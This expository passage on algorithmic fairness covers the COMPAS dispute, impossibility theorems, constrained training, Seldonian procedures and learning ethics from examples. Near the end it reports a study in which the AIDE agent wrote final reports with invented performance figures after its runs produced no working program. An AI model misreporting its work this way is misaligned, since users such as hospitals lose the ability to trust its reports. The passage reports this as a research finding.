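In group A, the bank wrongly refuses 80 of the 800 people who would have repaid, or 10 per cent. In group B, it wrongly refuses 160 of 600, or 26.7 per cent. Someone who would have repaid is more than two and a half times as likely to be refused in group B as in group A.

This follows from counting alone. Let N be the number of applicants in a group, p the share who would default, and FNR the false negative rate, the share of defaulters the bank approves. The bank correctly refuses pN × (1 − FNR) people. For every PPV correct refusals there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so multiplying by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of wrong refusals. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of people who would repay, gives the false positive rate, or FPR:

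FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is Chouldechova's identity. It gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.10 for group A and 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.267 for group B. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the bank never refuses a good borrower or never refuses anyone who would default. The derivation makes no assumption about how the system works, so it applies to a neural network, a short list of rules or a loan officer.

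The bank could reduce wrong refusals in group B to 10 per cent, or 60 people. If it still caught 240 defaulters, it would refuse 300 people, 80 per cent of whom would have defaulted. The people refused in group B would then be much riskier than those refused in group A, so the bank would be holding group A to a stricter standard. To keep the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted at 60 per cent, it could refuse only 150 people in group B and would approve 310 of the 400 who would default. That would cost the bank money and leave 310 people with debts they could not pay.

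Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that fairness conditions can conflict in the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cut-off. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, people who would default have the same average score in both groups, and people who would repay also have the same average score in both groups. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal default rates.

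A short calculation shows why. Suppose both groups have the same average risk score x among people who would default, and the same average y among people who would repay. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its default rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). For group A this gives y = 0.25 × (1 − x), and for group B y = 0.667 × (1 − x). Both equations can hold only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the system predicts with certainty who would default.

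Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups' rates are almost equal. *On Fairness and Calibration* shows that a system can stay calibrated and equalise only one kind of error, such as false negatives, but that the result is no better than taking an existing system and randomising some of its predictions. *Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness* (2023) argues that in some realistic circumstances any system that satisfies counterfactual fairness will violate both equal error rates and predictive parity.

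### The dispute over COMPAS

These theorems grew out of a public argument about COMPAS, the courts' risk score. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published a comparison of defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests in the two years after scoring. Its article *Machine Bias* reported that 61 per cent of the people whom the score marked as likely to reoffend were arrested again. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reported that such predictions were right at similar rates for the two main racial groups, 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants.

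COMPAS's mistakes differed sharply by race. Among defendants who were not rearrested, it had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were, it had rated 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Anthony Flores and his colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica, argued that calibration was the proper test and that COMPAS passed it. Chouldechova found from the data that the score was roughly calibrated and met predictive parity at ProPublica's cut-off and higher ones, but that its error rates differed between the groups at every cut-off.

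So both sides had calculated correctly. In Chouldechova's version of the data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Combining these rates with the reliability and false negative figures above in the identity gives false positive rates of 44 and 23 per cent, almost exactly what ProPublica found. Northpointe could not have equalised both error rates while keeping its high-risk label equally reliable for both groups unless its predictions were perfect.

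Both sides could also appeal to the old principle that like cases should be treated alike, because it does not specify which similarities matter. ProPublica compared people who went on to behave similarly, while Northpointe compared people who had received similar scores from the system.

ProPublica made a mistake in assembling its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the mistake had raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. But correcting it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main complaint still holds.

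A more serious difficulty is that the courts care about crimes, but the data record arrests. If the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, they will arrest more Black people for the same conduct. Some of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent would then come from policing, and a score calibrated to arrests would carry that effect into later defendants' scores. Even a bank's default records, which seem more reliable, can have a similar flaw. If the bank used to charge one group higher interest, it helped cause some of that group's defaults.

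### Is calibration the only real requirement?

The standards conflict, so perhaps fairness does not require all of them. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) considers eleven statistical standards and argues that fairness requires none of them, except possibly calibration.

Hedden argues from an imaginary case in which everyone receives a coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Everyone then goes at random into room A or room B. A system predicts whose coins will land heads by reading each label and predicting heads if the number is above 0.5. It is hard to see how this could be unfair to anyone because of the room they are in.

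Now suppose room A has twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has ten people with 0.6 and ten with 0.4. If the coins land just as their labels suggest, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B, and the false negative rates are 10 and 40 per cent. When the system predicts heads, it is right 75 per cent of the time in room A but only 60 per cent in room B. It also predicts heads for twelve people in room A and ten in room B. Of the fairness criteria, only calibration still holds, because a coin labelled 0.6 has the same chance of landing heads in either room. The other differences arise because room B contains more borderline coins.

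Hedden admits that races are not like rooms, since race is the basis of past oppression and affects what features people have. But a single fair system that violates a standard is enough to show that fairness doesn't require that standard. Hedden also allows that unequal error rates may be evidence that something is wrong.

Even if calibration is necessary for fairness, it is not sufficient, as Hedden accepts. Imagine that our bank gives everyone in group A a risk score of 0.2 and everyone in group B a score of 0.4, which are the groups' true default rates. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but with a cut-off of 0.3, the bank would approve all of group A and refuse all of group B, including the 600 people who would have repaid. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt show in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that in many settings ordinary training produces calibration without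 anyone aiming for it. A bank that advertises its system as calibrated may therefore have done nothing to make it fair.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing for everybody. People belong to many groups at once. Suppose 100 Black applicants have a risk score of 0.3 and 30 of them default, as calibration requires. If half are women and only 10 of those 50 default, the score overstates the women's risk by half. The bank could also calibrate for Black women, but the same problem could arise for Black women over fifty, or for those in a particular trade. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, so someone who defends calibration by race has to explain why race, rather than another grouping, determines what an individual's score means.

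Another objection concerns the coins in Hedden's argument. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a paper Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò and others, which points out that a coin's chance of landing heads is a fact about that coin, and that anyone could check it by tossing the coin a thousand times. A bank cannot lend to the same person a thousand times, so it predicts what she will do from what other people did. The paper accepts that Hedden's argument is correct about coins but says the argument leaves open what fairness requires of predictions based on other people's records, which include nearly all predictions that learned systems make about people.

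In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that even calibration is necessary for fairness. People don't think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring automatically means unfair bias, and it is hard to see why adding an algorithm should change this.

Many philosophers think the right standard depends on what someone does with the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of using COMPAS to decide who receives helpful services instead of who stays in jail. A false positive would then be a person who got help without needing it, so Black defendants would have much less reason to complain about a higher rate of false positives. Likewise, the 160 good borrowers in group B whom our bank's system wrongly marks as risky have a serious complaint if the bank refuses them loans because of their scores, but hardly any if it offers them free advice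 on managing debt.

This seems right, and it is compatible with much of what Hedden says, because Hedden is making a claim about predictions and allows that decisions based on them can be unfair. Hedden mentions using different cut-offs for different groups as a possible remedy. But the coin argument is then of limited use to the bank, which has to decide whom to refuse, and a person who would have repaid loses something if refused.

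### When equal treatment is a mistake

A system can be unfair even if changing a person's group never changes its answer, though people sometimes treat this as enough for fairness. For example, a bank that sends every applicant the same printed form treats a blind applicant worse than the rest, but it would pass a test that compares what blind and sighted applicants receive and rewards identical results.

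In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) collected cases in which language models ignore differences that matter. For instance, Google's Gemini suggested the English actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. Of the 37 existing fairness tests for language models that they reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault.

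They then wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike. In one, a shop bans its staff from wearing headwear, and the model has to choose which item the shop may forbid an interviewee to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The right answer is the cap, because American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice. Some questions are descriptive, meaning facts or laws settle the answer. Others, such as whether employers should make more effort to recruit Black management analysts, are normative and depend on values.

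A model's difference awareness is the share of questions it answers correctly in the first half, where it should distinguish between groups. A model could score well by always distinguishing between groups, so a second score, contextual awareness, takes the number of those correct answers and divides it by that number plus the number of times the model picked out a group when it should have treated both alike. If a model makes 600 of the 1,000 distinctions it should and 200 that it should not, it scores 0.6 on difference awareness and 0.75 on contextual awareness.

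Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored 0.95 or higher on popular fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on either of the new measures. Telling models to avoid bias lowered their difference awareness in nearly every case. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in some occupation would answer that neither sex was.

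Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can often recognise the relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule to apply. In tests of ten models, having the model identify which differences matter before deciding worked significantly better than asking for a decision straight away. If that explanation is right, developers need to make models use the information they already have about social groups, and may not need to teach them much more.

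Someone still has to decide which differences matter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject the values behind their normative questions, so they let users choose which sets of questions to apply. Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They had to label each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, and they developed the labeling policy with experts in the relevant fields.

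### What to settle before training, and who should settle it

Training will push the system toward some standard whether or not anyone has chosen one, and by default that will often be calibration. So before training, the bank should state what outcome it wants to predict and whether its records measure that outcome equally well for everyone. It should name the groups it will compare, including combinations such as Black women, since, as Hu argues, good figures for one grouping can hide bad ones for another. It must also state when a difference in treatment is legitimate.

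Then the bank has to decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake. In criminal justice, Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag someone who reoffends is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging someone who does not. Such a wide range suggests that people disagree about values as well as facts. Finally, the bank has to decide which standard takes priority when two conflict, as they will with default rates of 20 and 40 per cent.

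Engineers can work out the consequences of each choice. For example, they can tell the bank that, if refusals are to stay equally reliable, cutting wrong refusals in group B from 160 to 60 raises the number of approved borrowers who will default from 160 to 310. Their training does not qualify them to say whether that is worth it. Legislatures and courts should set the outer limits, as they do for human lenders. Within those limits, the decision belongs to the bank's directors, who are answerable for it, but they should not decide alone because they have an interest in the result. They should hear from people who would bear the mistakes, both good borrowers whom the bank might refuse and people who have defaulted on loans they should never have received. A regulator should be able to overrule the directors.

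The kidney exchange described earlier shows that designers can ask the public about such questions. But a survey has limits here, because a majority may be content with errors that fall mostly on a minority.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* adds that whoever picks a measure of fairness should record why. The bank, for example, could write a page explaining why it preferred equally reliable refusals to equal error rates. A court could then ask the directors to justify wrongly refusing one good borrower in ten from group A and more than one in four from group B.

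## Can fairness be imposed as a mathematical condition during training?

Once the bank's directors have picked a fairness standard, engineers can build it into training as a condition. Nobody has to read the learned rule, because the condition applies only to the finished system's decisions. The condition can reduce a gap between two groups to a chosen size, often with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't address groups or harms that nobody thought to list.

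### A price on the gap

Take the earlier example of 1,000 applicants from each group. The system wrongly refused 10 per cent of the good borrowers in group A and 26.7 per cent in group B, a gap of 16.7 percentage points. Counting the defaulters it approved as well, it was wrong about 480 of the 2,000 applicants, an error of 0.24. Suppose the directors will tolerate a gap of 5 points. If θ (theta) stands for the parameters, the training problem is now

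minimise error(θ) subject to gap(θ) ≤ 0.05

Training pushes a single quantity down, so engineers fold the condition into the objective with a multiplier, λ:

error(θ) + λ × (gap(θ) − 0.05)

Here λ is the penalty for exceeding the limit, and the procedure adjusts it during training. Angelino and colleagues used λ for the penalty on each extra rule and fixed it in advance.

Suppose λ starts at zero, so there is no penalty for the gap. The procedure runs the system on the records, counts the wrong refusals and measures a gap 0.1167 above the limit. It raises λ in proportion to this excess. With a step size of 2, the new λ is 0 + 2 × 0.1167 = 0.233.

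Now suppose a small change in the parameters would lead the system to approve 70 more people in group B, 30 of whom would repay and 40 of whom would default. The error would rise to 0.245 and the gap would fall to 11.67 points. While λ was zero, training would have rejected this change. With the new λ, the objective comes to

before the change: 0.240 + 0.233 × 0.1167 = 0.267

after the change: 0.245 + 0.233 × 0.0667 = 0.261

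so training makes the change. The gap is still too large, so the next cycle raises λ to 0.367, which makes further changes of this kind worthwhile. If the gap dropped below 5 points, λ would fall again, though never below zero.

No one looks at what the parameters mean at any point in this cycle. The system may have reduced the influence of addresses, or it may have increased the influence of some other fact that is common among good borrowers in group B. The procedure requires only the decision, the outcome and the applicant's group for each record. A bank that keeps no record of race therefore cannot measure the gap it is supposed to limit.

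### Reweighting the records

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turned this cycle into a wrapper that works with almost any learning procedure. The wrapper converts the multipliers into penalties on individual records. Suppose the condition is equal approval rates, the groups are the same size, and the current system approves too many people in group A. The wrapper might then add 0.2 to the penalty for approving anyone in group A and subtract 0.2 in group B. Approving a future defaulter now counts as 1.2 mistakes in group A and 0.8 in group B, while refusing a good borrower counts as 0.8 in group A and 1.2 in group B.

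The learning procedure receives the same records with these new weights and trains as usual. The wrapper then measures the resulting system's approval rates, adjusts the weights and trains again. The software Fairlearn implements this method. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on such methods, the procedure inside Fairlearn's wrapper "does not need to have any knowledge of the desired fairness constraints". So the inner system can be a short list of rules or a large neural network.

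The method produces a collection of the systems trained along the way and picks one at random for each decision. The collection as a whole comes close to the lowest error that the condition allows, but two identical applicants can get different answers by chance, which would be hard to explain to the one the bank refused. Agarwal and colleagues also describe how to choose a single system by trying a range of multipliers and picking the best result. That system may be somewhat less accurate or exceed the limit slightly, and the search becomes impractical with more than a few conditions.

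They tested the wrapper on four datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 people, holding back a quarter of each for testing. The tasks included predicting reoffending from the COMPAS data and predicting who would pass the bar exam. Almost every method they compared, including theirs, removed much of the gap with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was a Dutch census task, where error rose most in relative terms.

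The wrapper cannot impose calibration or predictive parity. These standards concern the people who receive a certain score or decision, and that group changes whenever the system changes. Northpointe defended COMPAS by appealing to predictive parity, so a court that agreed with Northpointe could not use this method to enforce that standard.

### Moving the cut-offs after training

An older approach leaves training unchanged and adjusts the decisions afterwards. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) take a finished score and choose a separate cut-off for each group so that the decisions meet the fairness condition. They tested this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They assumed that a lender profits from applicants with more than an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting, where default meant falling at least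 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months.

With no fairness condition, the lender earns most by setting each group's cut-off at the score where 82 per cent of that group do not default. The other policies earn less:

| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal rates of wrong refusal | 92.8% |
| Equal rates of both kinds of error | 80.2% |
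| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

With one cut-off score for everyone, Black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equalising the rate of wrong refusals across groups removes that difference and costs the lender about 7 per cent of its profit. Equalising the rate of wrong approvals as well costs far more, because the score predicts less well for some groups and the lender has to be as inaccurate for everyone as it is for the group with the worst predictions. It also has to decide some borderline cases at random. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this cost because it falls on the lender, which can invest in better data, rather than on the good borrowers it wrongly refuses, who can do nothing about poor predictions.

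Separate cut-offs require the bank to know each applicant's race when it decides and to openly hold applicants of different races to different scores. This is a serious obstacle because the law mostly requires lenders to ignore race. Agarwal and colleagues' wrapper uses race only during training.

Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit on every method of this kind, using two hypothetical worlds. In the first, the best score relies partly on a fact such as the languages spoken in an applicant's home, which reveals the group but has no other bearing on repayment. In the second, it relies only on something like income, which differs between the groups and directly affects repayment. Most people would object much more to the score in the first world, but the statistics linking scores, groups and outcomes can be identical in both, so no condition based only on those statistics can distinguish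 between them. Hardt and colleagues therefore warn against treating their own criterion as proof of fairness.

### A procedure that can return nothing

A system that meets a fairness condition on old records may fail to meet it on new applicants. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) designed procedures, which they call Seldonian, that return a system only after it passes a statistical test.

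The user supplies a measure of the unwanted behaviour, a limit on it, and the largest acceptable probability of exceeding that limit, often 5 per cent. In the version that predicts a number, the procedure then works like this:

1. It sets aside 80 per cent of the records and doesn't touch them while choosing a system.
2. It uses the other 20 per cent to find a candidate, the most accurate system that it expects to pass the coming test.
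3. It runs the candidate on the untouched records and calculates how large the true gap could plausibly be.
4. If that upper bound is within the limit, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns the message "No Solution Found".

The split matters because a candidate chosen with the help of the test records would look better on them than it really is.

Applied to the bank, the test might pair each good borrower from group A with one from group B. A pair counts as 1 if the system refuses only the borrower from B, −1 if it refuses only the borrower from A, and 0 otherwise. The average over m pairs is the measured gap. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, then gives

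upper bound = measured gap + 2 × √(ln 40 / 2m)

where the 2 is the distance from −1 to 1, and the 40 comes from allowing a 2.5 per cent chance of error in each direction. Suppose the measured gap is 3 points and the limit is 5. With 2,000 pairs the margin is 6.1 points, the upper bound is 9.1, and the bank gets no system. With 20,000 pairs the margin shrinks to 1.9 points, the upper bound is 4.9, and the candidate passes.

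Hoeffding's inequality gives conservative bounds because it holds for any distribution of results. In a simulated hiring problem, a procedure that used it needed about 300,000 records to return a system more than half the time. A variant that used Student's t-test needed about 10,000, but its guarantee is approximate because the test's assumptions are only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call such variants quasi-Seldonian.

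They used the quasi-Seldonian version on records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict grades in the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exams. A university could use such predictions to filter applications, according to a UMass Amherst page on the work. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. The new procedures kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with roughly 95 per cent probability.

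Another experiment used 250 trials to test predictions of which students would have a grade average above 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian procedures reliably met all five. Fairlearn and a competing method called Fairness Constraints each violated at least one. The comparison slightly favors the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian procedures because the other methods always had to produce a model, while these two could return none, though a bank might well prefer that to an unfair system.

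The last experiment compared penalising a harmful outcome with testing for it. The team used a simulator of human metabolism to look for better rules for insulin doses in type 1 diabetes. A standard procedure often proposed rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian procedure never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with between one and five months of data.

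### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee has the form

P(gap of the returned system ≤ limit) ≥ 0.95

and the probability is about the data. If the bank could collect a fresh set of records many times and run the procedure on each, no more than about 5 per cent of the runs would return a system whose true gap exceeds the limit. Any particular system either exceeds it or does not. The guarantee also doesn't give each applicant a 95 per cent chance of fair treatment, because the gap is an average over a group.

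Runs that end in "No Solution Found" count as successes. If 90 runs in 100 returned nothing and 10 returned a system, five of those ten systems could be unfair without breaking the guarantee. A bank whose runs usually return nothing should therefore be less confident in the system it finally gets.

The risk grows if the bank tries again. Thomas and colleagues note that after k runs, the chance of at least one bad system can reach k times the chance for one run, so ten attempts at 5 per cent each could mean a 50 per cent risk. The bank can keep the total risk to at most 5 per cent by requiring 99.5 per cent confidence for each attempt, but it will then need more records.

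The guarantee also assumes that future applicants resemble the people in the records. Thomas and colleagues list protection against changes in the population as an open problem. A bank has this problem from the start because its repayment records omit everyone it refused. To measure the gap in wrong refusals properly, it would have to lend to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and accept some losses.

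When the procedure returns nothing, the bank still has to decide on its applications. Thomas and colleagues suggest falling back on whatever was in place before, which at the bank may be loan officers whom nobody has ever tested in this way.

### Groups that nobody listed

Suppose the bank limits the gap in wrong refusals between Black and white applicants, and separately between men and women. Among 400 good borrowers, the system produces these results:

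| | Good borrowers | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 100 | 20 |
| Black men | 100 | 0 |
| White women | 100 | 0 |
| White men | 100 | 20 |

The rate of wrong refusals is 10 per cent for Black applicants, white applicants, women and men. The gaps by race and by sex are both zero, yet the system wrongly refuses one in five good borrowers among Black women and none among Black men. Nothing in training rules out this result, since it satisfies every condition the bank set.

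The obvious remedy is to add combinations of protected attributes to the list. In 2018, Michael Kearns and others extended an early version of Agarwal and colleagues' method to cover them. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024, so 40,000 records would leave an average of 39 people in each. The error in measuring a group's rate typically shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so it is ten times larger for a group of 100 than for a group of 10,000. A bank can protect only a few dozen combinations well, so someone has to choose them.

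Fairness can worsen on a measure that the training condition omits, just as it can for a group that the condition omits. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, tested a method that trains a predictor alongside a second network that tries to guess the protected attribute from the predictions. On a task of predicting who earns over 50,000 dollars, the method cut the gap between the sexes in favourable predictions from 18.1 to 4.8 points. But among people who did earn that much, the gap grew from 9.6 to 21.8 points. On the COMPAS data, the method widened both gaps.

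### Do language models do better?

That result came from a larger comparison, in which Li and colleagues compared eight conventional bias-reduction methods with eight that rely on a language model. Each of the six tasks paired records on income, reoffending or credit-card default with sex, race or age. They trained on 80 per cent of the records, tested on the rest, and repeated everything three times. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, received each person's record as a sentence, along with 16 solved examples chosen or altered to encourage fair answers.

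On average, the conventional methods' gaps were 48 to 60 per cent smaller, depending on the measure, and their accuracy was 11 per cent higher. They were significantly fairer in 13 of 18 comparisons. In predicting credit-card default with sex as the protected attribute, they were right 81.0 per cent of the time with an average approval gap of 1.2 points, while the language model was right 66.9 per cent of the time with a gap of 3.7 points. Reducing bias barely lowered the conventional methods' accuracy on this task, since the same kinds of model with no correction were right 81.3 per cent of the time.

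The result on the income tasks was the same with four stronger models, including GPT-5, though all four are older than today's best. Earlier studies had reported better results for language models, probably because they used test sets with equal numbers from each group and each outcome. When Li and colleagues switched from such a set to a natural sample, the language model's gap between groups in favourable predictions more than doubled.

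The language models were given only 16 examples in a prompt, while the conventional systems were trained on thousands of records. Li and colleagues therefore also trained two small language models on the full records. This closed most of the gap, especially when they first corrected the data with a conventional method, but the language models were not significantly fairer than the conventional systems in any of the 18 comparisons. For ordinary loan data, a bank has little reason to replace a small model trained under a fairness condition with a language model prompted with a few well-chosen examples.

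### Asking an agent to build a fair system

A bank or hospital without engineers might instead ask an AI agent to write and run the training program. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026), Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter tried this with melanoma, a skin cancer that a classifier may detect less well on dark skin. They gave two agents, AIDE and MLZero, over 17,000 training images labelled by skin tone. They tested the resulting classifiers on 656 other images, balanced between light and dark skin.

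The team ran each agent seven times on each of four instructions. The simplest was to build a model that separates malignant from benign lesions. The next added "Be fair towards skin tone", the third specified the gap to minimise, and the most detailed also included possible remedies such as reweighting. The team measured quality by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They measured unfairness as the difference in AUC between the skin-tone groups with the best and worst results.

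Every classifier the agents built scored at least 10 points below a panel of dermatologists, and programs written by human experts were more accurate and fairer than the agents' classifiers. When AIDE was simply asked to be fair, none of its seven programs read the column recording skin tone. When the instruction mentioned the gap, three of the seven measured it correctly and tried to reduce it. With the most detailed instruction, all seven did so, but the classifiers were no fairer.

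The classifiers were often close to guessing on images of the darkest skin, and giving those images more weight did not teach the classifiers to recognise cancer in them. A constrained method could still meet a strict limit on the gap by making the classifier worse on light skin, which would help no patient. To avoid this, the human experts' programs chose the version of the classifier with the best compromise between overall AUC and the gap. The fairest of these programs also trained on images from which researchers had removed duplicates and errors.

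This was a small exploratory study using agents that ran on GPT-4.1-generation models, so current agents may write much better programs. Richter and colleagues also found a problem that would matter with any agent. When a software fault caused some of AIDE's runs to end without a single working program, the agent still produced final reports with invented performance figures. A hospital that relied on such a report would have believed it had a tested classifier.

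## Can a system learn right and wrong from examples of human judgement?

A fairness condition covers only the groups and harms that somebody thought to list. Another approach is to train a system on many cases that people have judged, so that it learns the standard behind their judgements, including any part they cannot put into words. Systems built this way often agree with people about familiar kinds of case, but any finite set of examples fits more than one rule.

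### Many rules fit the same examples

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who learns to write the series 0, 2, 4, 6 and passes every test up to 1,000. When the teacher tells the pupil to continue, the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and believes this follows the same rule. The teacher's examples all fit "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 up to 1,000, then add 4".

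Saul Kripke turned this into a harder puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's past sums fit both operations. The person could reply that adding means counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. Kripke argues that the person's disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle the question either, because people are also disposed to make some mistakes, so what they will answer may differ from what they should answer. On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, no fact about the person alone makes 125 correct. People can call it correct only because they belong to a community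 whose members check one another's answers.

A learned system avoids part of the puzzle, because its parameters determine what it will output for any application, whether or not anyone can interpret them. But the bank cannot tell from the examples which rule the system has learned, and nothing in the parameters makes that rule the right one.

Suppose a loan officer with a reputation for fairness makes five decisions, and the bank trains a system on them:

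| Applicant | Yearly income | Loan | District | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 240,000 | North | Approve |
| 2 | 50,000 | 150,000 | North | Approve |
| 3 | 60,000 | 210,000 | North | Approve |
| 4 | 40,000 | 200,000 | South | Refuse |
| 5 | 70,000 | 420,000 | South | Refuse |

The officer approves any loan of up to four times the applicant's income. A system that approves everyone from the North and refuses everyone from the South would also match all five decisions. The officer would approve a sixth applicant who lives in the South, earns 60,000 and wants to borrow 180,000, but the system would refuse.

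Training must still produce one rule, and every training procedure favours some rules over others. A procedure that favours simple rules could choose the unfair one here, because that rule needs only the district column, while the officer's rule needs two columns and a division. If the bank added the sixth applicant to the records, marked as approved, the simple district rule would no longer fit, but a rule that lets Northerners borrow four times their income and Southerners three times would fit all six decisions.

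Even for a short application form, a huge number of rules can fit the same examples. Five yes-or-no questions distinguish 2⁵ = 32 kinds of applicant, and a rule assigns "approve" or "refuse" to each kind. Decisions about five kinds leave the other 27 open, so 2²⁷ rules, or about 134 million, fit the examples. Each example of a new kind halves that number. A single rule remains only when the examples cover all 32 kinds, and then there are no new kinds left to apply it to.

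The bank can do better by choosing examples that distinguish the rule it wants from unfair ones, such as pairs of applicants with identical finances from different districts. But somebody has to think of the unfair rule first. The problem also affects far more capable systems. Researchers have taught language models two different values using identical examples.

### A network for killing and letting die

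Some philosophers doubt that moral judgement follows rules. Jonathan Dancy believes that moral questions have right answers but that nobody needs principles to find them. He suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. The philosopher Guarini tested this suggestion with a small network that classifies cases about two people, Jack and Jill. In each case, one kills the other or allows the other to die, and the descriptions draw on six motives and eight consequences.

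The network receives a case one phrase at a time. It has eight input units, 24 units in a middle layer and one output unit. Another 24 units store the middle layer's previous state, so the network can combine "Jill", "kills" and "Jack" with whatever comes next. Guarini trained it on 59 cases to output 1 for permissible actions and −1 for impermissible ones, and tested it on 267 others. Training worked much better when the network received target answers for parts of a case as well as for the whole.

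Some cases resemble a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up attached to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. In the training data, Guarini labelled letting someone die to escape such a burden as permissible, and killing someone for the same purpose as impermissible. The network was trained on only four cases of each kind, but it classified all 66 test cases of these two kinds in line with the labels.

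The network also gave sensible answers to fragments. It classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although Guarini had never trained it directly on that sentence. When a meaningless signal replaced the verb in a case that ended with someone escaping a burden, it classified the action as permissible. Guarini infers that the network counts killing against an action and escaping a burden in its favour. That looks more like weighing principles against each other than judging without them.

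Guarini then examined the middle layer, treating its 24 values for each case as a point in space and measuring how far the point lay from the permissible and impermissible cases. One case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases, even though the network's final output was "impermissible". Guarini attributes this to the first set of weights letting the escape outweigh the killing, and the second set reversing this. He acknowledges that a different measure of distance might give a different result. Still, checking only the verdicts would not have revealed this conflict. The experiment is also tiny, with cases built from only two people, two verbs and 14 other phrases.

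### A readable principle from ethicists' judgements

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) tried to learn from examples without producing an opaque rule. An ethicist compares two possible actions and scores how far each one satisfies or violates certain duties. The program then searches for a principle that fits all the ethicist's choices.

One set of cases concerns a car that can take control from its driver. Each action gets a score on three duties, which are to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers leaving the driver alone, so the program records that action's advantage on each duty, (0, 0, 2). In the second case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The ethicist prefers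 taking control, which has an advantage of (0, 2, −2).

The program starts with a principle so loose that it ranks every action above every other. It raises the minimum advantage required on each duty until the principle no longer endorses any choice the ethicist rejected. If this also excludes a choice the ethicist made, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. After two cases, it prefers an action if

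(lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or lane ≥ 1

where each word stands for the action's advantage on that duty. Six cases, with two more duties about speeding and imminent harm, produced a principle with five alternative clauses.

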